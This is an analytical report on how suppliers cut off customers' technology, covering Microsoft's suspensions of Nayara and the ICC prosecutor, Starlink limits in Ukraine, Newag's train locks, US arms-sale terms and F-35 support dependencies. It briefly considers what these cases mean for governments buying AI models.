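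These rules bind few suppliers, because only Maryland and Virginia ever enacted UCITA, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. Even there, section 816 does not cover hosted services. Section 814 covers contracts for access to another company's computers, and it lets the supplier end access after a material breach by the customer, without giving notice or considering harm to others. The American Law Institute's principles also exclude hosted services. As far as these rules go, a company that rents out access to an AI model on its own servers can therefore cut off a hospital or a ministry, although Logisticon could not lawfully have cut off Revlon's warehouses.

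### Closed accounts

On 18 July 2025 the European Union put the Indian refiner Nayara Energy under sanctions, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including email. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. Nayara is a private company, not a government customer, but it is large enough that a shutdown would matter to a government. It has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

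Nayara lost access to its own records as well as the software. It turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*. In the United States, the model law's section on automatic locks does not authorise a lock that keeps a customer from its own information.

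Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. It complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports. It also argued that its licences were valid and that Microsoft should have given notice. The petition relied on India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect a party until an arbitrator can hear the dispute. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara withdrew the case, keeping the right to return to court if it lost service again.

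No judge decided whether the sanctions had required Microsoft to act. Since Microsoft restored everything while Nayara was still under sanctions, the cut-off was probably broader or hastier than it needed to be. The extent of the harm is less clear. Nayara did cut back its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After the services came back, Nayara said there had been no disruption to business continuity, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). However, Nayara had reason to play down the harm when reassuring customers, and to emphasize it when seeking an urgent injunction.

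Microsoft took much longer to act against the Israeli military unit that stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. *The Guardian* published its first story on 6 August 2025, and Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. By the newspaper's account, the unit left during Microsoft's inquiry, moving as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first story. Microsoft acted on better evidence against the unit than it seems to have had against Nayara, but by then there was less left to switch off. The restriction was also narrower, and Microsoft's other services to the Israeli ministry kept running. No end date has been announced.

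The International Criminal Court's case involved a single account. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It later said the court had made the decision itself, a statement it had to correct.

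If Microsoft did warn the court that it would lose the service unless it disconnected Khan, a sanction against one man nearly cut off an institution with about 900 staff. Microsoft never had to carry out the threat. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX divides the ground into cells and decides in which of them a Starlink terminal will connect. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink within months of Russia's invasion in February 2022.

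In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had ordered an engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. According to people Reuters interviewed, at least a hundred terminals went dark. Troops lost communications, drones stopped sending pictures, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the account is right, this was the fastest and most dangerous cut-off described here, and users had no warning.

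In a better-known episode from the same month, Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Early accounts said that he had turned off an existing service, which his biographer later corrected. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and also that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval. The first explanation fits Chavez's classification of the refusal as the supplier's choice, while the second puts at least part of the decision on Washington.

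In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, because it had never meant the service for offensive use. Ukraine did not sue SpaceX over the restrictions. It got firmer terms when the Pentagon, a much larger SpaceX customer, announced in June 2023 that it would buy Starlink service for Ukraine.

### Trains that would not start

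Regional railways in Poland bought electric trains from Newag without knowing that they contained the manufacturer's lock. The railways hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul some of the trains. Trains began failing after service as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish train manufacturer threatens hackers who unbricked their trains* (2023). SPS could find nothing wrong, so one of its employees searched online for Polish hackers and found a group called Dragon Sector.

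The hackers copied the software from the trains' onboard computers and analysed it. They reported finding code that disabled a train after it had stood for days at coordinates matching the workshops of Newag's competitors. RAILTARGET reports that another function would stop a train after a million kilometres. The group got the trains running again. Once the story was public, other railways described similar failures, and Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings credible, but Newag denies them.

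If the hackers are right, Newag's code shows that a lock can be a poor test of whether a customer has breached its contract. A train standing at a rival workshop was enough to trigger the lock, and nothing suggests that the railways had broken a contract term. Passengers lost their trains because of a commercial interest that Newag could hardly have defended in court.

In July 2024 Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw after they removed the locks, alleging defamation and copyright infringement and seeking €1.37 million (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* later described two suits, one for $1.7 million over copyright and unfair competition and one for $1.36 million over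 unfair competition and damage to Newag's reputation.

European law gives the defendants in the Polish case an argument. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, within limits that the contract can set. The Belgian state's recruitment agency had decompiled a program made by the software company Top System to disable a faulty function. The Polish case may depend on whether a hidden lock is an error and whether the hackers were correcting one. According to Techdirt, Newag has claimed both that the hackers modified its software and that they did not. The second claim would help Newag argue that they corrected nothing.

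### Who has to sue

| Case | What stopped | Stated or reported cause | How long | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon, 1990 | Inventory software | Unpaid bill | Three days | By the customer; settled |
| Newag, from 2021 | Regional trains | Repair by a rival, according to the hackers | Until hackers unlocked them | By the supplier, against the repairer and hackers |
| Starlink, 2022 | Coverage in parts of Kherson | Musk's order, according to Reuters | Not public | None |
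| Criminal Court, 2025 | One email account | US sanctions | He changed provider | None |
| Nayara, 2025 | Email and cloud services | EU sanctions | Less than two weeks | By the customer; withdrawn |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Some storage and AI services | Breach of usage terms | No end announced | None |

When a supplier relies on its contract, it has to sue, and the customer keeps the product in the meantime. If the supplier cuts off the product instead, the customer has to find a court with power over the supplier and persuade it to act quickly, while working without its email or software. Revlon and Nayara both got their service back without a ruling. Logisticon restored Revlon's software before Revlon sued. Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after the Delhi court issued notice, so going to court probably helped Nayara.

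The public bodies in the table did not go to court. The Israeli ministry would have had to open its surveillance programme to a court to show that it had kept to the terms. The International Criminal Court had no contract claim that could override American sanctions. Ukraine needed Starlink every day of the war, and suing its only supplier of such a service over a lost battle would have risked losing it.

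An American agency buying on GSA terms has less need to sue, because those terms forbid the supplier from suspending service on its own. A foreign ministry has to negotiate the same protection. A notice period like UCITA's would give the ministry time to go to court, and a right to download data would have let Nayara keep its files. Neither would help if the supplier's own government ordered an immediate cut-off.

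## What do American arms sale terms let the seller enforce?

The US government sells weapons directly to other governments through a programme called foreign military sales. Because the seller is itself a government, the buyer knows that any decision to cut it off was the government's and not a company's. The buyer promises to use the weapons only for certain purposes. The United States has agreed not to take disputes over a broken promise to a tribunal, and the standard terms give it no right to take back or disable the weapons. Its main power is to stop delivering whatever the buyer still needs.

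### From request to spare parts

A sale starts when the buyer's government sends a Letter of Request. The Pentagon answers with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which lists the items, their estimated cost and delivery dates, and the terms of sale. For a large sale, the administration must first notify Congress, which can pass a law to block it. A NATO ally's purchase can go ahead fifteen days after that notice. A senior committee member can also put an informal "hold" on a sale beforehand, and the administration usually waits even though the hold has no legal force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

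The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, normally keeps an offer open for 85 days, including 60 for the buyer's review, according to its manual. The buyer accepts by signing and paying a deposit. The Pentagon then takes the weapons from its own stocks or buys them from a manufacturer under the same rules it follows when buying for itself. Ownership usually passes to the buyer at the manufacturer's loading dock.

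A fighter aircraft needs spare parts, repairs and training for decades, and the buyer can order these through further letters of offer on similar terms. A country that has received every aircraft it ordered therefore still depends on American deliveries.

A government can also buy directly from an American manufacturer, in a direct commercial sale. The manufacturer then needs an export licence from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Secretary of State can revoke that licence without warning.

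### What the buyer signs

Every buyer gets identical standard terms, according to DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a chapter of the Pentagon's training textbook. The version in force when the Pentagon prepares an offer applies for the life of the sale. The main restrictions in DSCA's current text are these:

- The buyer may use the arms for internal security, legitimate self-defence, stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and collective action consistent with the UN Charter. The text also allows public works by the armies of poorer countries, and purposes named in a defence agreement with the United States.
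- The buyer may not pass the arms, their parts or the related training to anyone else without written American consent. It may not modify or copy them without consent either.
- The buyer must guard the arms about as well as the United States would.
- American officials may investigate reports of misuse, inspect the arms and read the buyer's inventory records.
- The United States may cancel or suspend the sale before delivery "under unusual and compelling circumstances" when its national interest requires.
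- The two governments will settle disagreements by consulting each other, and will not refer them "to any international tribunal or third party".

The right to suspend ends for each item when the United States delivers it. The United States may also build in anti-tamper protection, a technical control meant to keep a buyer from getting at secret components, but this does not limit where the buyer aims the weapon.

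These terms carry out the Arms Export Control Act. Section 4 lists the permitted purposes. Section 3, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, makes the buyer's promises a condition of sale and sets the penalty for a "substantial violation", meaning one that is large in quantity or grave in its consequences. The President must report to Congress promptly after learning that such a violation may have occurred. The buyer loses its eligibility only if the President formally finds a violation or Congress does so by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

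A buyer that uses arms for a forbidden purpose can lose American credit, new cash sales and the delivery of earlier orders. If it gives the arms away or fails to guard them, it loses only credit and loan guarantees under section 3. The President can find a misuse and still let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress has made its own finding of misuse. The buyer regains eligibility once the President determines that the violation has ended and accepts assurances that it won't happen again.

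The Act doesn't define "internal security" or "legitimate self-defense". This leaves the President and Congress to decide what they mean, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* points out. After Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunis in 1985, the Reagan administration said it could not condone the raid but called it understandable as self-defence, and found no violation.

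Neither a President nor Congress formally found a substantial violation between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and the Research Service's 2012 review. They had little reason to, because other sections of the Act let the executive halt deliveries without such a finding whenever foreign policy or the national interest calls for it. An administration can use those sections to punish a buyer, or avoid punishing it by reporting only that a violation "may" have occurred.

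### Checking what buyers do

The Act also requires the government to monitor how buyers use American arms. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government sales, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial ones (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, *Transfer of Defense Articles*, 2023).

Pentagon staff at American embassies do most of the Golden Sentry work. They must check at least one American item each quarter, which they can do while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items, such as night vision devices and some missiles, they inspect the storage site every year and count the stock by serial number. An inspector can discover that missiles are missing, but not what the buyer fired them at. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2022 that the programme was not designed to detect use for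 a forbidden purpose.

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) traced what happened after inspectors and others reported possible violations. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 incidents. Twelve had come to light through the press or social media, and buyers had reported fifteen. The State Department, which must investigate, had recorded no status or findings for 76 of the 158. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the department for more than three years. One official did not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle.

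The auditors picked twelve incidents, each in a different country, and asked the State Department for its records. The department could document its findings or actions in only two. While the twelve were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries. In one of the documented cases, the department decided that a buyer had not misused an aircraft, because the letter of offer had never clearly defined the limits on how the aircraft could be used.

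The department has sometimes acted. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country involved and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. But between 2019 and February 2025 it told Congress of only three violations, and judged none of them substantial. Although the law calls for a report when a substantial violation may have occurred, officials told the auditors that they usually wait until they have confirmed one. The department accepted all of GAO's recommendations.

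Monitoring is harder in war, when limits on use matter most. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the most closely monitored items in Israel before the war in Gaza and for 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News (2025), which reported on an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general. GAO found in 2024 that American staff could not reach some sensitive weapons in Ukraine, so the Pentagon let Ukrainian officials report on them. Another GAO review found that when other countries passed American arms to Ukraine with permission, neither the Pentagon nor the State Department verified that the arms had arrived.

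Blue Lantern officials often check the parties to a commercial sale before the goods leave the United States. In the 2025 fiscal year they began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of the more than 350 cases they closed, 27% ended unfavourably, most often because someone refused to cooperate. Officials use a watch list to choose cases, so the rate for all exports is probably lower. The State Department can easily penalise a company by denying a pending licence or removing the company from it.

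### What happened when the United States withheld arms

| Buyer | American complaint | What the United States withheld | For how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1974 | Used American arms in Cyprus | Sales, credit and deliveries, later only some | February 1975 to September 1978 | Troops stayed |
| Indonesia, 1975 | Used American arms in East Timor | New offers, but not existing orders | Until July 1976 | Troops stayed |
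| Israel, 1981 | Bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor | 14 F-16 and two F-15 aircraft | About ten weeks | Received all the aircraft |
| Argentina, 1982 | Invaded the Falkland Islands | Older orders not yet delivered | Five months | Lost the islands to British forces |
| Israel, 1982 | May have used cluster bombs on civilian areas in Lebanon | New cluster bombs | July 1982 to November 1988 | Used cluster munitions in Lebanon again in 2006 |
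| Turkey, 2019 | Bought a Russian air defence system | F-35 aircraft | From July 2019 | Kept the Russian system |

Turkey suffered the harshest cut-off before 2019. In July 1974, after a coup in Cyprus brought in a more pro-Greek government, Turkey invaded, saying it was protecting Turkish Cypriots, and went on to occupy the northern third of the island. In late July President Nixon paused credit and major new sales but kept routine spare parts flowing. His successor, Gerald Ford, continued the pause until October. Ford and Congress disagreed about whether Turkey had substantially violated its 1947 agreement with the United States. Congress imposed an embargo against Ford's wishes, and after two presidential waivers it took lasting effect on 5 February 1975.

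Within a couple of months of the embargo, half of Turkey's military aircraft were out of use for lack of spare parts, according to *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978* (Durmaz, 2014), a thesis by a Turkish army officer. Turkey retaliated by taking control of American installations on its territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)-U.S. Relations*. Congress partly lifted the embargo that October, and President Carter ended it in 1978. Turkish troops are still in Cyprus. Durmaz argues that the embargo pushed Turkey to build its own arms industry, which exported $1.4 billion of equipment in 2013. Because of the dispute, the standard terms still require every buyer to promise not to use American arms to further the division of Cyprus.

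The 1982 action against Israel was much narrower. Israel had agreed in 1952 to use American equipment only for self-defence and similar purposes. On 15 July 1982 the Reagan administration determined that Israel "may" have broken this agreement, and four days later it stopped new exports of cluster bombs. The ban did not cover other weapons or the cluster bombs Israel already had. After Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, the State Department told Congress that Israel may have violated its agreements again. In May 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs over Israel's planned assault on Rafah, in Gaza. Israel went ahead with the assault, and the Trump administration released the bombs in January 2025.

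The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, not for misusing American weapons. Turkey was a partner in the programme, planned to buy 100 of the fighters and made hundreds of their parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the Russian S-400, and American officials feared that running the system near F-35s would help Russia learn how to detect them. The first S-400 parts reached Turkey on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced the removal five days later. Turkey's first F-35s were still in the United States, where its pilots were training, so the Americans kept them. Washington added sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency in December 2020.

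The standard terms don't forbid a buyer from buying Russian weapons. Turkey protested, but by 2025 it had neither received the F-35 nor given up its Russian S-400. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* lists the S-400 among the continuing differences between Turkey and the United States. A Turkish-built fighter first flew in February 2024, but its engines are American, so exporting them to Turkey requires American permission.

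No buyer in these six cases clearly reversed course because of the withheld arms. Argentina left the Falklands because British troops forced it out. These cases probably understate the effect of the power, because they include only governments that had already acted, not any that dropped a plan for fear of losing spare parts.

### Discretion over the next delivery

Unlike a software lock or a lawsuit over a licence, American arms sale terms let officials decide after a suspected breach whether to withhold something else the buyer wants. They can act within days, as the Reagan administration did in 1982, without having to prove a breach. They can also ignore a breach if they need good relations with the buyer.

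The strength of this threat depends on what the buyer still needs from the seller. The 1975 embargo affected Turkey almost at once because its aircraft needed American parts, whereas Israel could do without new cluster bombs for six years. A buyer that stockpiles parts or builds its own weapons gradually escapes the terms in practice, although it remains legally bound by them.

Buyers have good grounds for calling the terms one-sided. They must pay the full cost even if it exceeds the estimate, while the United States promises only its "best efforts" on price and delivery. A buyer that cancels pays all the resulting costs. The United States pays its suppliers' termination costs if it cancels, but under the terms, stopping deliveries does not in itself count as cancelling. According to the textbook, a buyer might not get all its money back, and the two governments will generally have to negotiate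 a political settlement. A buyer that has not misused American weapons can still lose its purchase, as Turkey did with its F-35s.

The American case for control starts with the danger of losing track of weapons. GAO describes two incidents in which a hostile armed group operated American vehicles, and a payment from the original buyer would not have undone that harm. The United States also sells without profit and gives buyers the same contract protections it arranges for itself. The consultation clause also stops the United States from taking a buyer to a tribunal. Foreign governments still accept these terms, and American arms transfers and related services reached a record $117.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, although some buyers have few comparable sellers.

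The American argument is strongest on transfer and storage, where the terms are fairly precise and an inspector can count missiles. It is weaker on what the weapons may be used for, because the United States left those terms undefined, interprets them alone and rarely applies them, and its inspectors check for other things. One compromise would exempt from embargoes the spare parts for weapons that the buyer has already paid for. That would answer much of the buyers' complaint but remove the part of the embargo on Turkey that hurt most.

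For AI, the seller's power to suspend would depend largely on whether the buyer received a copy of the model. If a government bought the model weights on these terms, the seller's right to suspend would end at delivery, as it does for a missile. Cloud-only deployment is closer to an ongoing service, so a similar clause would let the seller stop at any time. The seller could also have better evidence of how the buyer used the model than a Golden Sentry inspector would, because the requests would pass through its servers.

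## Can the United States switch off another country's F-35s?

Nobody has produced evidence that the United States can remotely disable another country's F-35s. But it can stop supplying the data, spare parts and software they need, which would make them harder to repair and easier to shoot down. Some of those effects would appear within days and others only after years.

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office manages support for all the jet's users, American and foreign. By March 2025, more than 1,100 of the jets were in service with 16 armed forces, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025).

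### The rumour and the denials

Rumours of an F-35 kill switch were circulating before 2025. They became a political issue after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 3 March that year. Newspapers in several European countries asked whether Washington could also disable the jets it had sold to its allies. According to UNITED24 Media, Christophe Gomart, a French member of the European Parliament and former head of French military intelligence, said that the F-35 has a system for blocking flight plans that the Pentagon dislikes, but no public evidence supports his claim.

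Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had "no indication" that the jets could be disabled remotely, which is weaker than a denial. He added that the programme relies on spare parts circulating among the countries that fly the F-35.

The Swiss defence ministry was firmer two days later. In a text that Lockheed Martin republished as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, it ruled out any remote control or blocking through the jet's electronics. It said Switzerland could use its weapons for its own defence without anyone's consent, but conceded that full independence would require Switzerland to develop the whole system itself, which it called unrealistic.

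Lockheed Martin at first emailed journalists a reminder of what the Belgians and Swiss had said, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The Joint Program Office said directly on 18 March that "there is no kill switch." It also promised all users the support they required, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’*. Lockheed's statement that day expressed its commitment to customers but did not mention a switch.

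None of the four ruled out the United States withholding support. The program office said it would keep supporting the jets, but a later administration could break that promise, and the office did not claim that anything would prevent this.

### Mission data files

A mission data file holds the information that an F-35 uses to recognise and avoid radars and missile batteries. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist, calls it the jet's "electronic battle manual". The file helps the jet identify targets while giving off few signals, and plot the route on which enemy radar is least likely to detect it.

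Specialists write a mission data file and test it in a laboratory, where simulators feed enemy signals to the same electronic warfare equipment the aircraft carries. Squadrons then load the file onto their jets, and pilots review recordings of their flights and tell the specialists how well it worked. US policy requires all development to happen in the United States, according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*.

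The specialists work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Foreign users pay for the work on their own files, but the United States bars them from running independent tests outside its mainland and reserves some jobs for American citizens, according to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*. That page describes the Partner Support Complex, which served foreign users until the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron took over its role in May 2026 (Brown, 2026, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*).

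Some users could do more without American help than others. The Complex had one laboratory where 40 British and 20 Australian staff worked with 30 Americans, and another where 15 Italians and Norwegians worked with 35 Americans. A team of 40 Americans did the work for every other foreign user. A country starting from nothing would need years to catch up. Italy's first specialist reached Eglin in 2017, and the Italian team finished its first file in 2022, with American help. Britain asked for its own laboratory and renewed the request in 2006, but the United States refused in 2009, by Sweetman's account.

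After a cut-off, a country could keep using the last file it received. That file would still help against radars it described correctly, but would become less useful as the enemy introduced new radars or changed its signals. Sweetman says that updates during a conflict are "rapid and frequent", so in a war with Russia, losing them could probably begin to matter within days or weeks. In peacetime, a squadron might not notice for months.

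### ALIS and ODIN

The F-35's logistics system tracks the condition of each jet, orders parts and helps squadrons plan missions. Since 2020 the Pentagon has been moving from the original version, ALIS, to a successor called ODIN. The move was still under way in February 2026, according to *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026).

Defense News (2016) described ALIS as a chain of servers. Each squadron's server connected to a national server, which connected to a single global server where users ordered parts. A squadron could work offline for about thirty days and upload its records when it reconnected. The program office said that maintainers could keep records by hand if the outage lasted longer, as they do for older jets. GAO, however, reported users' fears that the failure of one central server could take the whole fleet offline.

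The general who ran the Air Force's supply command compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something. Crews could refuel a jet, fly it and replace a part from their own stock. But the people managing the supply chain would not know that the crews needed another part until the crews reported it through ALIS.

ALIS doesn't stop a jet from taking off. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020) found that wrong or missing records often caused ALIS to flag sound aircraft as unfit to fly, and that squadron leaders sometimes flew them anyway. According to The Aviationist, neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the jet's flight controls.

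The system keeps maintenance records, but according to TWZ, squadrons also use it to load mission data files. A country without access might therefore struggle to load a new file even if its own specialists could write one. TWZ also considers whether the United States could ground a country's jets by sending false information through the network. It leaves open whether this is feasible, and notes that doing so would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the fleet.

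### Spare parts, software and weapons

Users of the F-35 share most of their spare parts, repair depots and training. Many electronic units arrive sealed, and users must send them to designated facilities for repair. The stealth coating also needs special equipment.

The American fleet struggles even with full support. Between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years, the share of time its jets could fly at least one of their assigned missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Some of the latest drop came from new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late, but parts shortages were a persistent cause.

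No government has published an estimate of how long a fleet would last without new parts. A country could use its stock of parts and then strip some jets to repair others. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that a cut-off would "quickly" hobble the aircraft. Turkey lost the use of half its military aircraft within a couple of months of the 1975 embargo, and those aircraft were simpler than the F-35. A reasonable guess is that an F-35 fleet would last weeks to months, depending on the size of the country's stock.

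Losing software upgrades would take longer to matter. A jet would keep its current version but get no later fixes or support for new weapons. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said in February 2026 that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters, and that its owner could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone, meaning remove the maker's restrictions and install other software.

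The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) explains why a customer is unlikely to be able to alter the jet's software on its own. The F-35's design is secret, but modern military aircraft normally check a cryptographic signature before they run any code. If the F-35 does too, it would reject altered software unless the customer had the maker's signing keys. This is a much stronger control than the expiry date in Blueport's program, which the Air Force's contractor simply edited. Trevithick adds that a jailbroken jet would still need American parts.

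Missiles already in a country's stockpile would keep working. The Swiss ministry says its air-to-air missiles remain usable without the optional upgrades. A country would run short only after firing its stock, which could take days in a heavy war and might never happen in peacetime. The American nuclear bombs that some allies' F-35s would carry are different, because the United States keeps custody of them until their approved use.

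The thirty-day figure in this table comes from the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. The other times are rough inferences.

| What the United States withholds | When it would begin to matter | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mission data | Days or weeks in a war; perhaps months in peacetime | The last file loaded |
| Access to ALIS or ODIN | After about 30 days for maintenance records; sooner for a squadron that needs a new data file | Flying, and repairs from local stock |
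| Spare parts | Weeks to months | Jets whose parts still work |
| Software upgrades | Months to years | The version already installed |
| Weapons | When stocks run out | Weapons in store |

### Israel's exception

Israel is the only country known to have negotiated terms that remove much of this dependence. It may install its own software on its F-35s, operate them outside the ALIS and ODIN network, and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. It also uses a unique F-35 test aircraft to support its fleet.

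Israel's system isn't fully independent, although The Aviationist describes it that way. Israel still needs spare parts from abroad, though TWZ thinks it has some additional sources. The Air Force's page on the Partner Support Complex lists Israel among the countries that paid for the complex's mission data work, but how much Israel relied on that work isn't public. Israel also gets most of its bombs from the United States, which held back a shipment in 2024.

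### What happened in Ukraine

The United States paused support to Ukraine from 3 to 11 March 2025, according to CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*. Ukraine doesn't fly F-35s, but the pause is the closest real example of what happens when the United States withdraws several kinds of support from a military at war.

Intelligence stopped first because it cannot be stockpiled in advance. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied commercial satellite images. Ukraine still had its own reconnaissance drones and whatever its European allies could share.

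Ammunition would have taken longer to run out. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, expected Ukraine to feel the shortage within weeks, as it used up its stocks of shells and of parts for air defence and artillery. It did not think Europe could make up the difference. The pause ended too soon to test this forecast.

The closest parallel to the F-35 was Ukraine's fleet of F-16s, older American fighters that Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands had donated. The jets carry jamming pods, which confuse enemy radar with radio signals. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, said an American electronic warfare squadron had reprogrammed the jets' systems for use against Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine’s F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* explains that the pods need constant reprogramming because the Russians change their frequencies.

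During the pause, Forbes reported that the United States had stopped this support but could not simply turn the jets off (RBC-Ukraine, 2025, *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine*). The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express also expected a gradual decline, citing Venezuela, which has had to maintain its F-16s under an American arms embargo since 2006 (RBC-Ukraine, 2025, *How long can Ukraine's F-16s last without US support?*). The pause lasted eight days, which was too short to show how quickly the jammers would become less useful.

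A limit imposed in October 2026 worked much faster. Ukraine uses Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink, to control drones, and the drones began losing their connection above 161 kilometres an hour (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*). This hampered Ukraine's attack drones and the interceptors it uses against Russian attacks.

The people involved gave conflicting accounts of who had set the limit:

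- Elon Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits on Starshield. He later said that Ukraine had violated the terms of service, according to Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*.
- Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, also pointed to the terms of service (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*).
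- Reuters' sources said that the order came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A US official denied that President Trump had asked for it, according to i24NEWS.

In mid-November, Ukraine's president complained of renewed limits on Starshield. SpaceX denied any change, Trump said he had not heard of one, and US senators were seeking records, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says He Has Not Heard of Ukraine’s Reported Starshield Limits*.

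Someone in the United States can adjust the Starshield network while a customer is using it. An F-35 can fly and fight without a network connection, though less well, so the episode doesn't suggest that the jet has a similar control. It shows that a customer may learn little about a limit even when its effect is obvious.

### Why buyers can't check the denials

There are fairly strong reasons to doubt that the F-35 has a hidden switch. No one has found one despite more than a decade of rumours, and the United States has little need of one when it can withhold support. If a buyer found a switch, American arms exports would suffer badly, and an enemy that found it might use it. Some allies still reconsidered their orders in 2025 because of the unproven rumour and the politics around it.

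However, a switch would let Washington stop a raid planned for tomorrow. Cutting off parts would not, because the jets would take off with the parts they had. Parts and mission data matter more than any switch to a buyer that fears a long war without American help, but the denials that a switch exists matter a great deal to one that might use its jets briefly against Washington's wishes.

A foreign buyer has to take assurances about the F-35 largely on trust. The aircraft has about eight million lines of code, its electronic units arrive sealed, and foreign users are not allowed to run independent tests outside the United States. Even a thorough inspection would cover only the current software, and the next update could change it.

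Some evidence counts against remote control in flight. The Swiss newspaper NZZ (2021) reported that ground crews exchange a fighter's data on removable storage devices, not over a wireless link. But the article also said that nobody could rule out manipulation by the manufacturer. A file loaded on the ground could in principle contain an instruction that takes effect later, like a software time bomb.

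The officials who issue denials also have an interest in the purchase. The Swiss ministry had posted similar "corrections" insisting that it was buying its F-35s at a fixed price. According to blue News, the Swiss government had to accept extra costs after negotiations with the United States failed. The ministry may well be right about the switch, but its denial alone isn't enough to establish that.

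Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, argues that many buyers are worrying about the wrong thing, because a country that relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has a bigger problem than its F-35s. He estimates that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without them. The United States also depends on European companies, which make parts for the jet. That gives Washington a reason to hesitate, but it removed Turkey from the F-35 program even though Turkey also made parts.

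### What carries over to AI

A government that holds an AI model's weights is in a similar position to an F-35 user after a cut-off. The model keeps running but gradually becomes outdated. It has no data on events after its training, so a model that looks for weaknesses in computer networks would miss those found since, much as an old mission data file omits new radars. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an enemy with newer ones would gain an advantage.

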